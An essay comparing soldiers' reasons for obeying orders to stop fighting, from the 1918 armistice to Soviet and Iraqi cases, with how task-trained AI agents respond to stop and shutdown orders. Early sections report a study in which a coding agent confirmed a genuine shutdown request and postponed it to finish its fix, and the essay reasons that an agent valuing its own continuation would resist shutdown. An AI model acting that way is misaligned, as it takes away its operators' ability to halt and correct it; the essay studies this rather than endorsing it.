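# Why soldiers often welcome an order to stop fighting, and whether task-driven AI agents lean the other way

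## What an order to stop has to outweigh

Commanders order troops to stop fighting when governments suspend or end a war. Soldiers have often been glad of the order, partly because they were tired, feared punishment and wanted to live. The people who run AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with software tools, order them to stop when a task is cancelled, the budget runs short or something has gone wrong. An agent trained to complete tasks may have none of the soldiers' motives, and some theorists argue that it has a reason to carry on.

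British troops on the Western Front learned at breakfast time on 11 November 1918 that the fighting would end at eleven, according to the Scottish newspaper The Press and Journal. The Royal Canadian Regiment, a battalion then at Mons in Belgium, received its signal at about nine, according to the war diary on The Regimental Rogue, a regimental history website. The troops were to stand fast on whatever line they had reached by eleven and have no dealings with the enemy. The message included no reasons. Battalion headquarters passed it to the companies, and the diary mentions no trouble getting them to obey.

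The other case comes from *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which inserted shutdown requests into recordings of coding agents at work and looked at what the models did next. One model, Kimi K3, checked the digital signature on a request, received confirmation that it was genuine, and postponed the shutdown anyway. It explained that "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted", a reason one would not expect from an infantryman at Mons. Such responses were rare, between 0.8% and 3.6% of the total depending on the setting, and an agent's stated reason does not establish what caused its behaviour.

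### Ceasefires, halted tasks and shutdowns

The battalion's order put an armistice into effect. Many people use "armistice" and "ceasefire" interchangeably, and the research institute Chatham House notes that none of the terms for suspending hostilities has an authoritative definition. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law describes a ceasefire as an agreement to cease all military activity for a given time in a given area, though one side may also declare it alone. It describes an armistice as a military convention that suspends hostilities over the whole theatre of war, usually indefinitely. *Levie on the Law of War* adds that a general armistice covers all the forces of both sides, wherever they are. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), "ceasefire" was added to these terms after the Second World War, mainly by the press and politicians, and in legal language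 it can mean only the immediate effect of an armistice or a similar convention. Here, "ceasefire" means a suspension of fighting, and "armistice" means a formal agreement between the warring sides to suspend it.

Neither one legally ends the war. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2023) explains that if an armistice sets no duration, the parties may resume operations at any time, provided they give notice and keep to its terms. This is why the British order of 11 November required troops to maintain defensive precautions. They stopped fighting but remained armed, in their units and available for further orders.

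An agreement between governments also doesn't stop the fighting until someone passes it on to the troops. The National WWI Museum and Memorial's *Armistice* recounts that the delegates agreed to the armistice at 5 a.m., and that Marshal Ferdinand Foch, the Allied supreme commander, then sent word that hostilities would stop along the entire front at eleven. The Regimental Rogue reproduces the brigade's message to the Royal Canadian Regiment, which carries the code 0735, well over an hour before the battalion logged it. The order to stop is the final instruction that reaches the people fighting.

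For AI agents, the difference between halting a task and shutdown matters. Halting a task ends one activity but leaves the agent available for the next, much as the troops at Mons stood fast with their rifles. Shutdown ends the agent's operation. The requests that Biyani and colleagues wrote include a plain "Stop now, please", a notice that the requesting team has cancelled the task and will not merge the agent's changes, and an instruction to "terminate this instance immediately". The plain stop forbids the work but, unlike the cancellation notice, leaves the reason for doing it in place.

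An operator can often kill the agent's process from outside, however the agent responds. An order to stop matters when the operator relies on the agent to carry it out. Anything other than stopping counts as non-compliance, whether the agent refuses, postpones or silently carries on.

### How an AI agent works and what its training rewards

AI agents have no standard definition, as *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) notes, but recent descriptions agree on the main parts. *Sapien* (2026) describes a large language model paired with tools, functions that fetch information or change something, such as reading an email or making a bank transfer. A control program called the harness runs the model and tools in a loop. At each step, the harness gives the model the user's request and the history of actions so far, and the model either names the next tool to use or marks the task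 as complete.

An agent fixing a bug reads the report, opens a file, changes some lines and runs the tests. If tests fail, it reads the error messages and tries another change. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how this loop allows the agent to switch strategies in response to results, which is much of what makes agents useful. The run ordinarily ends when the model judges the work done. An order to stop that arrives midway enters the loop as more text, and it takes effect only if the model's next output is to stop.

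Software is the natural place to study this. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 and found that 67% were for software development. Over the same period, the share of usage going to tools that change something, rather than read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65%. An agent that edits files or moves money can do a good deal of harm by running on for a few extra steps, while one that can only read does little.

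The model's dispositions come from several stages of training. It first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Developers then train it on examples of instructions with good responses, and on judgements about which of two responses is better. For agents, they add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a program (sometimes another model) scores each attempt. For a bug fix, the score might be 1 if the repaired software passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable. Formally, it searches for parameters that maximize the expected score E[R(τ)], where τ is one whole attempt and R(τ) is its score.

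Under that scoring rule, an attempt that stops halfway fails the tests and earns 0, just as a botched repair does. If no order to stop ever appears during this training, it only pushes the agent towards finishing. But developers can include such orders in the exercises and give full marks for obeying them, and those exercises then push the agent towards stopping when told. Any resulting preference for finishing therefore comes from the choice of tasks and scoring rule rather than the training method itself, and developers publish rather little about those choices.

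A task-driven agent is one whose training rewarded completing tasks, whatever else it also rewarded. Today's agents have also had a lot of training in following instructions. But "stop" and "fix this bug" are both instructions, so a general readiness to follow instructions does not settle which one the agent should follow. The obvious answer is that a later instruction from the person in charge cancels an earlier one. Practice at fixing bugs does not teach this rule, so the model needs to have learned it elsewhere.

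### An inequality for comparing soldiers and agents

To compare soldiers with agents, it helps to write down everything that bears on the choice and see which entries each of them has. The following inequality is a bookkeeping device made for this comparison. It comes neither from military history nor from AI research, and nobody has measured its terms. Someone told to stop carries on only if

pG > c + hL + qF + O

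where

- p is the chance of finishing if one carries on, and G is the value of finishing;
- c is the running cost, meaning whatever makes each further step unwelcome;
- h is the added risk of death from continuing, and L is the value of one's own life;
- q is the chance of punishment for disobeying, and F is how bad the punishment would be;
- O is deference, the weight that the order carries simply because a legitimate authority gave it.

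All the values are values to the one who receives the order, in the same arbitrary units.

For an Allied soldier on the last morning of the war, the left-hand side was already small because little of G remained to fight for. The armistice required Germany to evacuate France, Belgium and Alsace-Lorraine, and the Allies had made its terms severe so that Germany could not resume fighting. They would get most of what one more attack might have won anyway. For a German soldier, p was near zero, however much he valued winning. His army had no hope left of ultimate victory, as the historian Peter Hart writes in the Australian War Memorial's *Armistice 1918*. An order to stop is easier to obey when it comes with the news that the goal is either secured or lost, but many orders to stop come without such news.

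The running cost c covers fatigue, cold, hunger and the strain of fear. In *Remembering the final moments of The Great War* (Hart, 2018), a corporal recalls that his unit was too exhausted to enjoy the armistice. It adds up with every further step, so c is a strong reason not to fight through another winter but a much weaker reason not to fight for another ten minutes.

The risk of death is different, because a soldier can be killed in ten minutes. Compton's *Hyon, the Final Action* records that the 19th Canadian Battalion took 52 casualties in its final action, at Hyon, just outside Mons, on 10 and 11 November. Even a small h matters when L is very large. Suppose a soldier values his own life at 10,000 units and taking one more village at 50, with a nine-in-ten chance of success. Then pG is 45, while an added one-in-a-hundred risk of death comes to 100. He stops, and he would stop even if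 he were fresh, safe from any court martial and indifferent to his officers. The numbers are invented, but the imbalance is realistic enough.

h measures the danger of continuing relative to the danger of stopping, so it depends on what the enemy does. An armistice commits both armies to stop at the same minute. If only one side stops, the men who obey may be in more danger than the men who keep firing. In that case, hL is negative and becomes a reason to keep fighting.

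Punishment, qF, also depends on the order. Until eleven o'clock a soldier risked a charge if he stopped fighting on his own initiative, but after eleven he risked one if he carried on. If he had been fighting mainly because he feared punishment, that fear now gave him a reason to stop.

The remaining term, O, is deference, the force an order has apart from the threat behind it and the relief it brings. It depends on the recipient believing that the order is genuine, which is why a brigade signal carries a sender's number and why Biyani and colleagues gave their agents a way to check signatures. We can't infer how large O was for the men at Mons from their conduct that morning, because every other term was already pushing them to stop, and they would have stopped even if O had been zero. To see deference at work in soldiers, we need cases in which the other terms were weak or favored fighting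 on.

The same inequality can be applied to a coding agent. The agent does not tire, and the operator pays for the computing, so c is near zero unless training penalised long runs. hL is zero because continuing to edit a file does not put a life at risk. The agent does not face a court martial. Developers may retrain a model that ignores orders, but it is doubtful that this prospect affects a model in the middle of a bug fix. If c, hL and qF are all near zero, the agent carries on whenever pG is greater than O. If the soldier's village is replaced with a nearly finished repair, again worth 45, deference alone has to supply 45 to make the agent stop. As the work nears its end, p rises towards 1, but nothing on the other side of the inequality has to rise with it.

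Two complications bear on whether everything then rests on O. The first is that G and L mean something weaker for an agent than for a person. Giving an agent a G means only that it behaves as if finishing had weight, not that it feels anything. The second is that if an agent behaved as if its own continued operation had weight, a shutdown order would put that weight on the left-hand side, because stopping would end its operation. The wish to live makes a soldier stop, but a similar disposition would make an agent resist the order.

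The contrast between soldier and agent also depends on why the agent values the repair. If training has produced an agent that fixes the bug only because the user wants it fixed, an order to stop reduces G to nothing, much as the armistice did for the Allied soldier, and the agent needs no separate deference to make it stop. If training has instead produced something like a fixed weight on passing the tests, G remains after the order and O has to exceed it. Much of the disagreement about task-driven agents is over which description is more accurate, and an agent could fit one in some situations and the other elsewhere.

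### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality describes a person or agent weighing things up, but they often act without doing so. One reason is habit. A veteran in Compton remembers that when a general read the armistice proclamation to the 19th Canadian Battalion, he and his friend did not believe it and "just waited for another order to start moving". If the next order had been to attack, they would presumably have gone. Another reason is emotion. The Australian War Memorial article quotes a German machine-gunner from the last weeks of the war who saw the man beside him killed, pushed the body off the ammunition belt and resumed firing "automatically", in a rage. No one had ordered him to stop, but it is hard to imagine him responding to such an order just then.

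Agents can also misunderstand an order to stop. One request in *ShutdownMod* was a notice that the agent had used 95% of its token budget (the amount of text it may process) and must terminate. Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to apply the fix quickly "before running out of budget". It had misread an order to stop as a deadline, so no value of O would have helped.

Some orders to stop never arrive, or arrive barely in time. A Year of War's *Armistice* reports that a British battalion headquarters received word of the armistice only at 10:10 and reached all its companies just before eleven. A regimental history quoted in a Great War Forum thread, *Nobody bothered to tell them the war was over*, describes a battalion of the Civil Service Rifles whose orders to march on Brussels were withdrawn at 2:30 that morning without explanation. The men heard a rumour of peace, stopped believing it when they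 met a whole division marching the other way, and believed it again when an aeroplane hung with coloured ribbons flew low overhead, sounding a klaxon. An officer passing in a motor car finally told them it was true.

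## Exhaustion and the wish to go home

Corporal Charles Hennessey, who also served in the Civil Service Rifles, remembered a soldiers' song about how happy the singer would be when the war was over and he had his civilian clothes back. In the testimony that Hart collected, Hennessey recalls that the men always sang it without joy, while waiting at some dreary ration dump or after too much white wine, because as far as they could see the war was never going to end. The armistice on 11 November spared his battalion an assault across the River Scheldt, and he remembers great surprise and joy.

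Others took longer to respond. Captain George Jameson of the Royal Field Artillery recalled that nobody would believe the news, because the war had been going on for years. When it sank in, he felt as if he had lost his job, "a terribly empty feeling". Private Donald Hodge found the quiet so strange that he and his comrades wanted to whisper, as if in church. In the Grenadier Guards, Private Norman Cliff threw his rifle, equipment and all his belongings into the air, and the men around him did the same. They then fell silent for a while before the excitement broke out again.

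Corporal Clifford Lane's unit was too exhausted to enjoy the armistice. The men had no alcohol, and they went back to their billets without cheering or singing. But Lane also remembers feeling thankful that it was all over, so a quiet unit may have welcomed the order as much as one that celebrated. Hart attributes such muted reactions partly to British reserve and partly to war-weariness. Men who had spent years controlling their feelings in battle could no longer respond to something so large. The tiredness that made them readier to stop also left them less able to celebrate.

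Jameson's emptiness is harder to interpret. For years the war had determined what he did each day, and now he had to ask himself where to go next. Losing that direction is a drawback of stopping, and it could give some soldiers a reason to carry on. But neither Jameson nor any of the other men Hart quotes recalls wanting the war back, although some units attacked that morning.

Hindsight may have shaped some of these memories. An Open University article on the mood of Armistice Day quotes a letter that Sergeant Arthur Vigurs wrote to his fiancée that morning. He called it a glorious ending and was glad to be on the winning side. According to the article, memoirs became much more sombre in the late 1920s and early 1930s, as Britons came to see the war as a waste. Veterans who gave their accounts later still had lived through that change. But some people were gloomy at the time. The poet Siegfried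 Sassoon wrote in his diary that the celebrations were loathsome. Ruby Ord of the Women's Army Auxiliary Corps recalled that the armistice made her realise the dead were not coming back. She was grieving for people the war had already killed, and would hardly have wanted it to continue.

### What soldiers said kept them going

Surveys from the Second World War are better evidence of how common the wish to go home was during the fighting than memories of one famous morning. The Research Branch of the US War Department questioned very large numbers of American soldiers, and the sociologist Samuel Stouffer and his colleagues published the results in *The American Soldier* (1949), whose second volume deals with combat.

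The researchers asked men who had already fought what, in their combat experience, had been most important "in making you want to keep going and do as well as you could". According to *Why They Fight* (Wong, Kolditz and colleagues, 2003), a study for the US Army War College, the most common answer was getting the war over so that they could go home. The next most common concerned the strong ties that men formed with each other in combat.

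The share of soldiers who gave the most common answer is harder to establish. *Stouffer, Research Scientists, Study G.I. Fears, Emotions*, a 1949 report on the book in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, puts it at nearly 60%. The desire to help the other men came second, but the newspaper gives no figure for it. It reports 10% for thoughts of home and loved ones, 9% for duty and self-respect, 5% for idealistic reasons and 2% for vindictiveness.

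These figures add up to about 86%, which leaves roughly 14% for all other answers. Helping the other men must have had more than 10% to come second, so less than about 4% remains for good leadership, discipline, staying alive and answers that fitted no category. That would be odd for an open question put to combat troops. The newspaper may have counted some of these answers in its largest figure, in which case 60% is too high. The ranking is more reliable, because Wong and colleagues took the same top two answers from the book itself.

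Later writers have often paid more attention to comradeship than to the wish to get the war over. Wong and colleagues call comradeship "the primary combat motivation" in the same sentence where they report that it came second. They may have thought that wanting the war to end describes what a soldier hopes for, while loyalty to the men beside him explains why he moves forward under fire. That distinction is fair when explaining why soldiers fight well, but wanting the war over, the most common answer, matters most when explaining why they are glad to stop.

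The Crimson also reports that mud and K-rations (the army's packaged meals) made a deeper impression on the men than the constant threat of death or injury. In terms of the inequality, soldiers noticed c more than hL. Discomfort may not have weighed more in their decisions, since a man can complain about his food every day and still care far more about being killed. But it was there even on days when nobody was shooting, so the men always had something they wanted to get away from.

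In 2003, Wong and colleagues put Stouffer's question to more than forty American troops in Iraq, including sixteen Marines. The interviews took place near Baghdad and Al Hillah, before major combat operations officially ended. Some soldiers again spoke of going home, but this time the most frequent answer was "fighting for my buddies". Many also said they were bringing freedom to Iraqis, though several came to that idea only after the shooting had died down and they met civilians who were pleased to see them.

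The difference from 1949 may be due to how long the soldiers had been fighting. Most of the troops in Iraq had been in continuous contact with the enemy for three weeks, and they were winning. Three weeks is not long enough to wear people down in the way Hennessey and Lane describe. Wong and colleagues warn that open-ended deployments strain soldiers' trust in the army, and they quote an infantryman who told *The New York Times* that he wanted someone to call Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, and "tell him our sorry asses are ready to go home".

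The comparison is loose, though, because Wong and colleagues give no counts and their sample is far smaller than Stouffer's. Their interviewees were also serving soldiers talking to researchers from their own army, and at least one addressed his interviewer as "sir". Soldiers probably find it easier to tell such an interviewer that they fought for their friends than that they wanted to leave.

### Why tired soldiers rarely stop alone

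The answers about comrades help to explain why so few men simply stopped fighting when so many wanted to go home. One American in Iraq told Wong and colleagues that if he gave up, he would not be helping his buddies. Another said that if a comrade died through his fault, it would be worse than death to him. For someone who feels like this, stopping alone has a drawback that the inequality omits, because it leaves the others with one man fewer.

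When the whole unit is ordered to stop fighting, no soldier lets his friends down by stopping. If the enemy stops too, the order also does more for his friends than he could have done by fighting beside them. So the loyalty that would have kept a tired man in the line all winter needn't make him hesitate over an armistice.

This may not all be loyalty. Wong and colleagues cite the military sociologist Charles Moskos, who interviewed American soldiers during the Vietnam War and suggested that their close bonds might come from concern for their own safety, with each man looking after the others because he needed them to look after him. An armistice would satisfy that motive too.

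Researchers also disagree about which kind of bond matters. Social cohesion is friendship and emotional closeness among members of a unit, while task cohesion is their shared commitment to a job that requires all of them. MacCoun, Kier and Belkin (2006), in *Does Social Cohesion Determine Motivation In Combat?*, argue against the theory that social cohesion rather than task cohesion determines how well units perform. If they are right, the motive that keeps a unit effective is harder to satisfy by stopping. An armistice keeps soldiers' friends alive even if the job is unfinished, but soldiers committed to the job may want to know whether it is done.

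### When wanting the war over is a reason to fight

Stouffer asked soldiers what kept them going, so a man who answered that he wanted to get the war over was giving a sensible reason to fight. If the army goes home when it has won, winning may be the quickest way home. The same wish gives him a reason to stop only when stopping would get him home sooner.

In the inequality, tiredness is therefore part of c, the ongoing burden, and always counts against continuing. Getting home is part of G, the value of finishing, as long as finishing is the only way to get there.

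Suppose a soldier with one more campaign ahead of him values getting home at 400 and winning at 100, in the same invented units as before, so G is 500. He thinks the campaign has a four-in-five chance of ending the war, which makes pG 400. Against that, he counts 150 for another season of cold, hunger and lost sleep, and 200 for a one-in-fifty risk of death if he values his life at 10,000. These total 350, which is less than 400, so he fights on even though he is worn out and frightened. This holds even if we ignore how his officers would punish him for refusing.

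An armistice then lets him get home by stopping, so getting home drops out of G, which should include only what he would gain by fighting but not by stopping. If the terms also secure nine-tenths of the victory, G falls to 10 and pG to 8. The burden of another campaign is still 350. He is as tired as he was the day before, but fighting would no longer get him anything he badly wants.

The result doesn't depend much on the terms. If the armistice had secured none of the victory, pG would be 80, still far below 350. If the enemy had also run out of ammunition, so that fighting on carried no risk, tiredness alone would come to 150, and he would still stop.

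An order that merely halts a winning advance is different. Suppose the soldier expects the war to go on afterwards and thinks the halt will bring him no nearer home. Getting home then stays in G, and pG stays at 400 against costs of 350. Deference and fear of punishment must together add at least 50 to make him stop. In practice he would also get some rest, which might be enough by itself. But he could reasonably resent this order because he wants to go home, which is also why he would have welcomed the armistice.

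For a coding agent, an order to stop usually resembles the halt more than the armistice. The soldier mostly wanted something outside the war, and the armistice let him have it without further fighting. An operator who cancels a half-finished repair doesn't normally provide a finished one, so an agent with a fixed weight on passing the tests gains nothing by stopping.

### The French mutinies of 1917

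Soldiers sometimes stopped fighting without an order. In April 1917 General Robert Nivelle, the French commander-in-chief, launched an offensive near Reims and along the Chemin des Dames, a heavily defended ridge. The Independent quotes a French officer as saying, "At 6am the battle began, at 7am it was lost." The attacks still continued, on and off, into June. On 27 May growing indiscipline turned into open mutiny. An estimated 30,000 men left the front-line trenches or refused to return to the front, and there were acts of defiance in almost half of the army's 113 divisions that spring.

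Officers read out an order from Nivelle announcing that the hour of sacrifice had arrived and that the men must not think about leave. Louis Barthas, a barrel-maker serving as a corporal, wrote in his diary that it only demoralised them. To them it meant new suffering and the prospect of an awful death, and "no one trusted the outcome of this new butchery".

His last complaint, which may be the most important, is about p. French soldiers had put up with suffering and danger for almost three years, but they no longer believed the attacks would achieve anything. If an attack has a one-in-twenty chance of ending the war, a G of 500 gives an expected gain of only 25, while a one-in-ten risk of death gives an expected loss of 1,000. Their orders were to go forward, so deference and fear of punishment now counted in favour of fighting, but for the men who refused, the two together were too weak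 to make up the difference.

Holding a trench was less dangerous than attacking, and it kept the German army from advancing further into France. Most of the mutineers seem to have gone on doing it. The historian Michael Neiberg, in a 2007 essay excerpted on the history blog Roads to the Great War, writes that in most cases they did not abandon their posts and that they took great care to hide their protests from the Germans. This is hard to reconcile with the 30,000 who left the trenches or would not go back. Perhaps many of them were already behind the lines when they refused, since Neiberg also mentions men from dozens of units who would not return to the front. The Independent judges that most of the protesters would have gone back to the trenches if the Germans had attacked. Nobody can check that, but almost all of them did fight again.

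The scale of the repression is disputed. Stories spread that French guns had shelled mutinous units and that the army had shot every tenth man in rebellious regiments. According to The Independent, the official records, which historians could consult only from the late 1970s, show far fewer executions. Of the 30,000 to 40,000 men who rebelled, courts condemned 629 to death and the army executed 75. Almost 3,000 others received lesser punishments.

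The historian Leonard Smith, whose study Neiberg draws on, regards the mutinies as essentially patriotic because few of the mutineers demanded an immediate end to the war under any circumstances. In his view, they refused both suicidal attacks and an endless wait in the trenches, and wanted their generals to run the war more sensibly. The French high command, however, was convinced that pacifists and socialists, encouraged by German agents, had incited the men.

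That last test is demanding, though, because with German troops on French soil, a man could long for peace and still refuse to accept just any terms. Neiberg agrees that the mutinies were aimed more at the military than at the war, but he also wants historians to consider them alongside the two Russian revolutions, a socialist initiative in Stockholm and a peace note from the Pope. The two wishes were compatible, and many men probably held both.

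The measures that calmed the army also suggest that the men would settle for less than peace. Nivelle's successor, General Philippe Pétain, restored leave, which met part of the wish to go home without ending the war. He improved the food and made sure the men saw him tasting their soup. He also attacked much less. The Independent describes a largely defensive army until the summer of 1918, though Neiberg points out that Pétain mounted two limited offensives in 1917. In terms of the inequality, Pétain lowered the running cost and the risk of death, and he avoided attacks that had little chance of success.

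### Tacit truces in the trenches

Elsewhere on the Western Front, men reduced the fighting without openly refusing orders, as the sociologist Tony Ashworth described in *Trench Warfare 1914–1918* (1980). In quiet sectors, British and German troops who faced each other for weeks would hold their fire at mealtimes or while the other side brought up its rations. When commanders insisted on some shooting, gunners might shell the same spot at the same hour each day, so that the men opposite knew when to keep clear. The two sides seldom discussed these arrangements. Each side kept to the routine because the other could retaliate if it was broken.

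This partly addressed the danger of being the only side to stop. As long as both sides kept to the routine, h fell for everyone, and so did much of the strain that makes up c. But the men were still in the trenches, and a tacit truce brought the end of the war no closer, so they had as much reason as anyone to welcome an armistice.

Senior commanders disliked these arrangements but had trouble detecting them, because a battery could fire its daily quota at an empty stretch of trench and still appear active in reports. Ashworth argues that raids did more to break them up. A party ordered to enter the enemy's trench and return with a prisoner could not easily fake the result, and the men it attacked had good reason to retaliate.

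## Fear of punishment and the value of survival

Commanders could break up a tacit truce by ordering raids, because a soldier who refused to join one risked a court martial. The British army kept punishing men for leaving the fight almost until the war ended. On 7 November 1918, four days before the armistice, it executed two deserters, Ernest Jackson and Louis Harris, according to Warfare History Network.

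### What armies punish

Military courts mostly deal with soldiers who stop fighting too early. The Western Front Association's *Discipline in the BEF* counts 332 British executions between August 1914 and the armistice. Of these, 266 were for desertion, 18 for cowardice, seven for quitting a post and two for casting away arms. Those four offences make up 88% of the total, and murder accounts for more than half of the rest. Five men were executed for disobeying a lawful order. That charge could apply to someone who kept firing after a ceasefire, but it more obviously fits men who refused to advance.

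Fear of punishment usually gives soldiers a reason to keep fighting until they are ordered to stop, when it becomes a reason to stop. If a soldier's fear of a court martial, allowing for his chance of escaping one, adds 60 units to the case for fighting, the order removes those 60 units and adds 60 to the case for stopping. That is a shift of 120, even if he feels no deference to the officer who gives the order.

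He has to believe the order, though. If he thinks there is a 60% chance that it is genuine, his expected punishment is 36 units for carrying on and 24 for stopping, a difference of only 12. If he thinks the chance is 40%, he still has more to fear from stopping than from fighting. This may help to explain why the men of the Civil Service Rifles did not act on the first rumour of peace.

### Did executions deter desertion?

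British officers were certain that the death penalty deterred desertion. General Horace Smith-Dorrien wrote that the only way to stop desertion was to carry out some death sentences. Chen (2025), in *The deterrent effect of the death penalty?*, tested this belief using British death sentences. Courts passed more than 3,000, but the army carried out only about 12% and quietly commuted the rest to lesser punishments. Soldiers heard about the executions but not the commutations.

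Historians have called the choice of which condemned men to execute a pitiless lottery, and the records support that description. In the working paper *The Deterrent Effect of the Death Penalty*, Chen found that the decisions had no relation to a man's rank, age or Irish ethnicity, and that the sequence of executions and commutations within a unit looked random. He could therefore compare absences in a division after an execution with absences after a commutation, much as if the army had run an experiment.

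Chen found only limited evidence that executions deterred anyone. Any deterrent effect depended on how often a division executed men, not on whether it had just done so. Executing Irish soldiers increased absences. After an Irish soldier was executed, 19% of the next absences were Irish, compared with 11% after a British soldier was executed and 13% after a death sentence was commuted. The chance of a further absence at any given time also rose two- to threefold. Chen argues that many Irish soldiers saw British command as less legitimate, so an execution caused resentment instead of fear.

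Punishment may still have affected the army as a whole. Recruits learned when they joined that desertion on active service could mean death, and the military police caught practically all absentees, usually within two weeks. Chen compares the effects of one more or one fewer execution in an army where every man already knew of the threat, so his results don't show how many soldiers would have left if nobody had punished them. He also had to identify Irish soldiers by their surnames, which will have put some men in the wrong group.

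Still, the Irish result suggests that deference and fear are separate. The army intended executions to raise the expected punishment, qF. If Chen is right about legitimacy, the executions also lowered deference, O, and for Irish soldiers this second effect was larger.

### Soviet soldiers and the police behind them

The Soviet army relied on fear far more heavily in the Second World War. In August 1941 its high command declared that soldiers who surrendered were deserters and that the state could arrest their families. In July 1942 another order created penal units for men accused of indiscipline, and blocking units to detain or execute soldiers who retreated. In *Fighting for Tyranny*, Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov (2022) examined whether men who had seen more of the state's violence before the war fought differently.

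They linked the records of about 11.6 million soldiers to the number of political arrests within ten kilometres of each man's birthplace, then compared men born in the same 25-kilometre square. Going from no arrests nearby to 32 raised a soldier's chance of being killed or wounded by 1.8 percentage points, from an average of about 21%. It lowered his chance of fleeing by 0.4 points and his chance of winning a medal for bravery by 0.7 points. They also compared men born on opposite sides of regional borders where the police had been much more active on one side. The effects were in the same directions but larger, at 6.3, 1.8 and 3.1 points respectively.

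The result for fleeing is the weakest. It narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, and it rests on counting all missing men as having fled, though some surely died fighting. The state might also have sent men from heavily repressed places to more dangerous posts. Rozenas and colleagues found no sign of this, even when they compared men in the same unit, but they cannot rule it out.

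To explain why the same men fled less and won fewer medals, they use a simple model. Each soldier has a level of effort, m, that he would choose if nobody punished him. Repression lowers m because it turns him against the state. It also leads him to expect a penalty if he falls short of the effort his commander orders, a. In slightly simplified notation, he chooses the effort e that minimises

(e − m)² + d(a − e)²

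where d is how severe he expects the penalty to be, and the second term applies only if e is below a. For a reluctant soldier the answer is e = (m + da)/(1 + d), a compromise between what he wants and what his commander wants. If m is 2, a is 10 and d is 3, he fights at 8. For a man who would have done at least as much as his orders required, the penalty changes nothing, and repression only makes him less keen. That is why medals become rarer.

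The model extends easily to orders to stop, though Rozenas and colleagues do not apply it to them. When commanders no longer punish men for failing to fight, the reluctant soldier drops immediately from 8 to 2, while a man whose own m was 10 stays at 10 until something else restrains him. An army that fights mainly from fear of punishment should therefore contain many soldiers who stop as soon as it is safe.

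Police officers serving with the army had a similar effect during the fighting. Lyall and Zhukov (2025), in *Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War*, tracked 1,048 Soviet divisions over 48 months and counted the officers of the NKVD, the secret police, whose job was to catch deserters and disloyal soldiers. When their number in a division doubled, the share of men reported missing tended to fall by 1.4 percentage points and the share killed to rise by 0.52 points. They translate this into three extra deaths for every two men deterred from fleeing. The percentages instead imply fewer extra deaths than men deterred, unless the two shares have different baselines, but the direction of each change is clear enough.

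Two similar divisions fought side by side near Leningrad in the autumn of 1941. The 168th had 57 NKVD officers and the 90th had one. The 168th launched repeated costly counterattacks, while the 90th managed only one in six weeks and steadily lost men to desertion. In October, prisoners made up 20.2% of the 90th's losses but only 3.7% of the 168th's.

Many of these men feared punishment because it could mean death. Rozenas and colleagues cite an estimate that an enlisted Soviet soldier at Stalingrad could expect to live for 24 hours. He had an overwhelming reason to stop fighting, but his own side might shoot him if he retreated. An armistice removes both the danger of combat and the danger of being shot for leaving it.

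### Iraqi prisoners in 2003

Wong and colleagues also asked more than 30 Iraqi prisoners of war at Camp Bucca, near Umm Qasr, Stouffer's question about what kept men going. Almost every prisoner described coercion, though the researchers had expected to hear about comrades or the defence of the homeland. The men feared the ruling Baath Party and the Fedayeen Saddam, a paramilitary force that hunted deserters. Several showed scars from earlier attempts to desert, and one still felt guilty because the authorities had jailed his mother when he went absent.

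American leaflets had urged the Iraqis to bury their weapons in the sand. Deserters kept them because they expected to meet death squads in the rear, even though carrying a weapon made American or British troops more likely to kill them. Wong and colleagues see this as clear evidence of how frightened the deserters were.

The prisoners did not usually fear their own officers. Several said they would have killed any officer who tried to make them fight and then surrendered anyway, but no prisoner described an officer trying. Small groups generally decided for themselves when to surrender, without waiting for a headquarters to give up, and some officers let them. Once advancing troops gave the men a chance to surrender, there was little else to keep them fighting. Their units were at no more than 40% of full strength, and any loyalty they felt was mostly to men of their own tribe or region.

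Prisoners have an obvious reason to tell their captors that someone forced them to fight, and the interviews left out everyone who fought on, escaped or died. But the scars and the decision to desert while armed are harder to explain as an attempt to please an interviewer. These men were willing to stop without an order if they could do so in a way that was less dangerous than fighting.

### Penalties in training and threats in a prompt

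Developers can penalise a model during training, and this changes it directly. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the change to the model's parameters after an attempt τ is

Δθ = η(R(τ) − b)∇log π(τ)

where θ stands for the parameters, η is a small step size, R(τ) is the score, b is the average score and π(τ) is the probability that the model gave to that attempt. The last part, ∇log π(τ), is the direction of change that would make the attempt more probable. Suppose an exercise includes an order to stop, with a score of 1 for stopping and 0 for carrying on, and half the attempts stop. The average is 0.5, so the update pushes towards stopping with a weight of 0.5 and away from carrying on with the same weight.

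A training penalty can work even if the model doesn't expect or dread it. The British army shot deserters to influence the men who heard about it, whereas training changes the offender itself, which may then stop when told to even if nobody will ever score it again. In the inequality, this kind of penalty belongs in O rather than in qF.

A threat in a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. It only adds text for the model to process, and the person who writes it usually has no means of carrying it out. Some users believe that threats make models work harder, and the Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said so. Meincke and colleagues tested the idea on difficult multiple-choice questions in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you – but will you care?* (2025). Neither threats nor offers of a tip generally changed a model's overall score significantly. Answers to individual questions sometimes became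 much better or worse, but nobody could have predicted which.

*Under Pressure* (2026) found larger effects in a very small model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B. The model attempted each of four tasks five times under each of eight emotional framings. It passed all the visible tests in one of 20 runs with a calm prompt, nine with a threat and ten with a framing built on approval, so the effect was not specific to threats. Threats also reduced the number of runs with explicitly honest language from seven to two. The differences between framings could easily shift with more runs or tasks, and a model this small is a poor guide to the agents that people use for serious work.

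Models can also give in to threats that ought not to matter. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes preliminary experiments in which even strong models often yielded to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The researchers had to add instructions telling the models not to yield. They suspect that training text contains very few pointless threats, and that those that look pointless generally work. If so, the model is repeating a familiar pattern in which people give in when threatened. This is quite different from a soldier working out what a court martial would do to him, because here F is zero and the threat still has an effect.

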